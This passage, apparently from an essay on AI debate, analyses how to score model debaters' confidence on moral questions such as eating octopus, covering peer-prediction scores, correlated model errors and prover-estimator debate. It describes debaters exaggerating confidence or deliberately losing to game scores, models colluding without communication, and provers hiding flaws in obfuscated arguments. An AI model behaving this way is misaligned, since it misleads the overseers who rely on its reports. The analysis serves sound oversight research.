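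The panel also needs something to read, and if it reads the transcript, the debaters can address it after all. Someone else could rewrite both sides' points as a plain list, but that person would then have some influence over the verdict.

The easiest test of this option is to add a third forecaster that has seen opinion polls about animals but not the debate. If it predicts the panel as well as the debaters do, the score reflects what the debaters know about public opinion and not what they know about the arguments.

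### Scoring against other models

The organiser could also compare the debaters' answers with other models' answers instead of people's, using the truth serum or one of the multi-question peer scores. He could collect thousands of answers at little cost. The scores would measure something about the population of models, such as whether a debater's answer is more common among them than they predicted.

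The two debaters can't serve as each other's peers. The truth serum needed at least ten judges in the octopus example, and the robust version needs three. The debaters are also about the worst pair he could choose, because he has told them to disagree. If he assigns the sides by coin toss and each debater reports its own side whatever it thinks about octopus, their scores will depend only on the assigned sides. Their reports will always differ, so each one perfectly predicts the other. Yuqing Kong's determinant method rewards any dependable relation between two sets of reports, and it would give this pair 256 times the score of two honest octopus judges. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method rewards only matches, so these debaters would lose half a point per question. But two teammates who argued the same side would gain half a point, as much as the judges who agreed to count words.

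The peers therefore have to be models with no part in the debate. They could be more copies of the debater, like the 64 responses that Mytsyk and colleagues scored against each other, but copies may agree too much to be useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports Takemoto's finding on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. Large models' preferences mostly matched the average person's, but they were almost deterministic, while people's were graded. If 99 copies in 100 say that eating octopus is wrong, asking all of them is hardly better than asking one. The survey also notes that models' moral judgments change with the language of the prompt, so an organiser could get more variety by asking in Spanish, though it's unclear what that variety would mean.

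Models from different companies do reach different verdicts. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's first rounds, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on 53.6% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 cleared the person who had posted the dilemma 84.9% of the time and Gemini 50.9%, so they would have agreed on at most 49% if their verdicts had been unrelated. The extra agreement of at least five points is more than the three points that honest octopus judges earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments, so a peer score would have some above-chance agreement to reward.

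That extra agreement may reflect shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, so the knowledge was there and the vote lost it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found errors to be more strongly correlated among more capable models. It also cites a standard formula for what this costs. If the errors of any two of n judges have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

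n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models are worth about two. With 0.2, they are worth about five, and adding more makes almost no difference.

The organiser could give one vote to each family of models instead of one to each copy. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) identifies dependent agents by their base model or by how often their answers match. It doesn't use the current best guess at the truth to judge dependence, because that is circular when the dependent group is the majority. But records of which model came from which won't show whether two companies trained on much of the same moral writing.

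Collusion is harder to prevent between models than between people because models can collude without communicating. Copies with the same instructions tend to arrive at the same answer, as the deceptive copies did in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Choosing the peers at random from several developers' models, after the debaters have reported, would at least stop a debater from tailoring its report to a known peer.

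An organiser can check how much the score depends on the choice of peers by scoring the same debaters against two pools, say one of American models and one of Chinese models. If debater A beats B in one pool and loses in the other, the ranking reflects the pools more than the debaters. If the pools agree, that is mildly encouraging, though they may share a mistake.

### When the debater also wants to win

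Developers train debaters to win, and the reward for winning can outweigh any of these scores. Suppose the organiser pays a prize for winning and subtracts the Brier loss on the debater's forecast of the verdict. A debater who states 50% confidence wins half the time, and each extra percentage point of stated confidence raises its chance of winning by a fifth of a point. If the prize is 1, the same as the largest possible Brier loss, the debater does best by reporting 67%, although its real chance is 53%. If the prize is 3, it does best by reporting 100%, although its real chance is 60%. The larger prize leads to more exaggeration because the scoring rule's penalty stays the same.

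A strong reward for calibration causes the opposite problem. Suppose a debater must argue that eating octopus is wrong to a judge who has a 30% chance of agreeing. If it argues well and raises that chance to 50%, its expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.25. If it argues so badly that the chance falls to 5%, and forecasts 5%, its expected loss falls to about 0.05. Once the Brier loss counts for more than about 2.2 times as much as the prize, the debater scores better by losing on purpose than by bringing the judge to 50%, and the judge misses the arguments that the debate was meant to produce.

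Carro and colleagues measured four models' opinions on dilemmas, described to each model a judge likely to hold the opposite opinion, and let it choose which side to defend in a debate. The models often switched to the described judge's side, but they rarely switched when given no description. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. The real judge never took on the described persona, so the experiment can't show whether switching would have helped persuade such a judge.

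The arguments don't reveal which side a model believes, either. When GPT-5 compared arguments from the same model, it rated those for the side the model disagreed with as clearer and more relevant. A judge who assumed the better-written argument was the sincere one would tend to guess wrong, which is a good reason to ask the model for its confidence separately.

A debater could be asked for its confidence before it is assigned a side, when it has nothing to defend. Prasad and Nguyen's models all placed their bets after learning their sides, so the bets don't measure how much asking earlier would help. Privacy alone does little, since opening bets averaged 64.1% when private and 63.5% when the opponent could see them. A model may also have no settled view to report. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, dropped every one on which any of their four models changed its answer when they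 reworded the question, and kept 145. An early report also still has to be scored in one of the three ways above.

One model could argue and earn the prize, while another reads the transcript, states a probability and is rewarded only for accuracy. That separates the rewards completely, provided the two models don't share weights. But the probability would no longer come from the debater, and the organiser wanted the debater's own because it may reflect information that the debater left out of its speech.

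**Mixing in questions with answers.** *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains debaters to state calibrated confidence on questions with known answers, with weights that trade calibration against accuracy. An organiser could put such questions among the moral ones and hope that the habit carries over. But a capable model can easily tell "Is an octopus a mollusc?" from "Is eating octopus wrong?", and could learn to be careful about the first and exaggerate on the second. The two kinds would be harder to tell apart if the factual questions came from the moral debate itself, such as how long an octopus survives out of water.

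A developer can test whether honest confidence reporting has carried over from factual questions to moral ones, without knowing any moral answers, by running the same debate twice with the sides swapped and comparing the confidence the debater reports in the moral claim. If it reports 85% for "eating octopus is wrong" when it argues for the claim and 30% when it argues against it, its reported confidence depends on the side it was assigned. If mixing factual questions into the training doesn't shrink that gap, it has failed.

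### Debates that run on probabilities

In all these schemes, the organiser adds a score to a debate that would go ahead without it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a debate that needs stated probabilities to proceed. One model, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them.

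1. The estimator states a probability for the current claim.
2. The prover reports whether that number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The program draws a true-or-false answer for each subclaim from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would follow. The prover gains the difference between the result and the estimator's earlier number if it named the right direction, and loses it if it named the wrong one. The estimator's payment is the exact opposite.
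5. The prover picks one subclaim and they repeat the process for higher stakes. In the last round, a person judges a piece small enough for her to assess, and her judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives "eating octopus is wrong" a probability of 50%, and the prover reports that this is too low. The prover splits the claim into three premises. Octopuses feel pain, the usual ways of killing them cause a lot of it, and causing that much pain for a meal is wrong. The estimator gives each premise 90% and treats them as independent, so all three hold with probability

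0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The prover earns an average of 0.729 − 0.5 = 0.229 times the stake for that round. The estimator could have avoided the loss by starting at 73% or by giving the premises lower probabilities.

The estimator can win only by stating numbers in which the prover can't find a predictable error, so winning is the same as being calibrated. This is hard to achieve with the other schemes.

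Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to address the problem of obfuscated arguments. A prover can argue that a large number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains one. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but may have no practical way to find which range contains the factor. In older forms of debate, the opponent had to point to the faulty range and would usually pick the wrong one. In this protocol, if there are ten ranges, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being the faulty one, which leaves the prover little to exploit. This would suit moral arguments well, because people are often sure that a clever argument goes wrong somewhere but can't say where.

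Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. The measure of stability, ρ, is the largest possible ratio of the chance of a wrong conclusion to the highest chance of error in any one subclaim. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

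Suppose eating octopus is wrong if at least six of ten considerations count against it. If nine do, it takes four mistakes to change the conclusion, and ρ is 2.25. If exactly six do, a single mistake changes it, and ρ is 6. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ raised to the number of rounds, so over three such rounds it is about 0.09 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The protocol would therefore favour moral arguments with plenty of support and give little reward for correct arguments about close calls, where people most want help.

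The theorems also treat the person's judgment in the last round as correct by definition. That is reasonable if the prover picks the premise about pain and keeps splitting it until it reaches something a biologist could check. If it picks "causing that much pain for a meal is wrong", the person must answer a moral question, and the estimator's 90% becomes a forecast of her answer. She is harder to sway than an ordinary debate judge, because she judges one narrow piece that the prover has to write without seeing the rest of the debate. But the prover chose how to divide the claim, and she might have answered differently if it had divided the claim another way.

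People can also accept every premise of a moral argument and reject its conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether they should then give up a premise or accept the conclusion, but the protocol always keeps the premises and accepts the conclusion. An organiser could find out how much this matters by giving a second group time to think about the whole claim and then asking what they believe. If they often rejected conclusions whose premises the first group had accepted one by one, the estimator's numbers could be perfectly calibrated for each premise and still be a poor guide to what people think about eating octopus.
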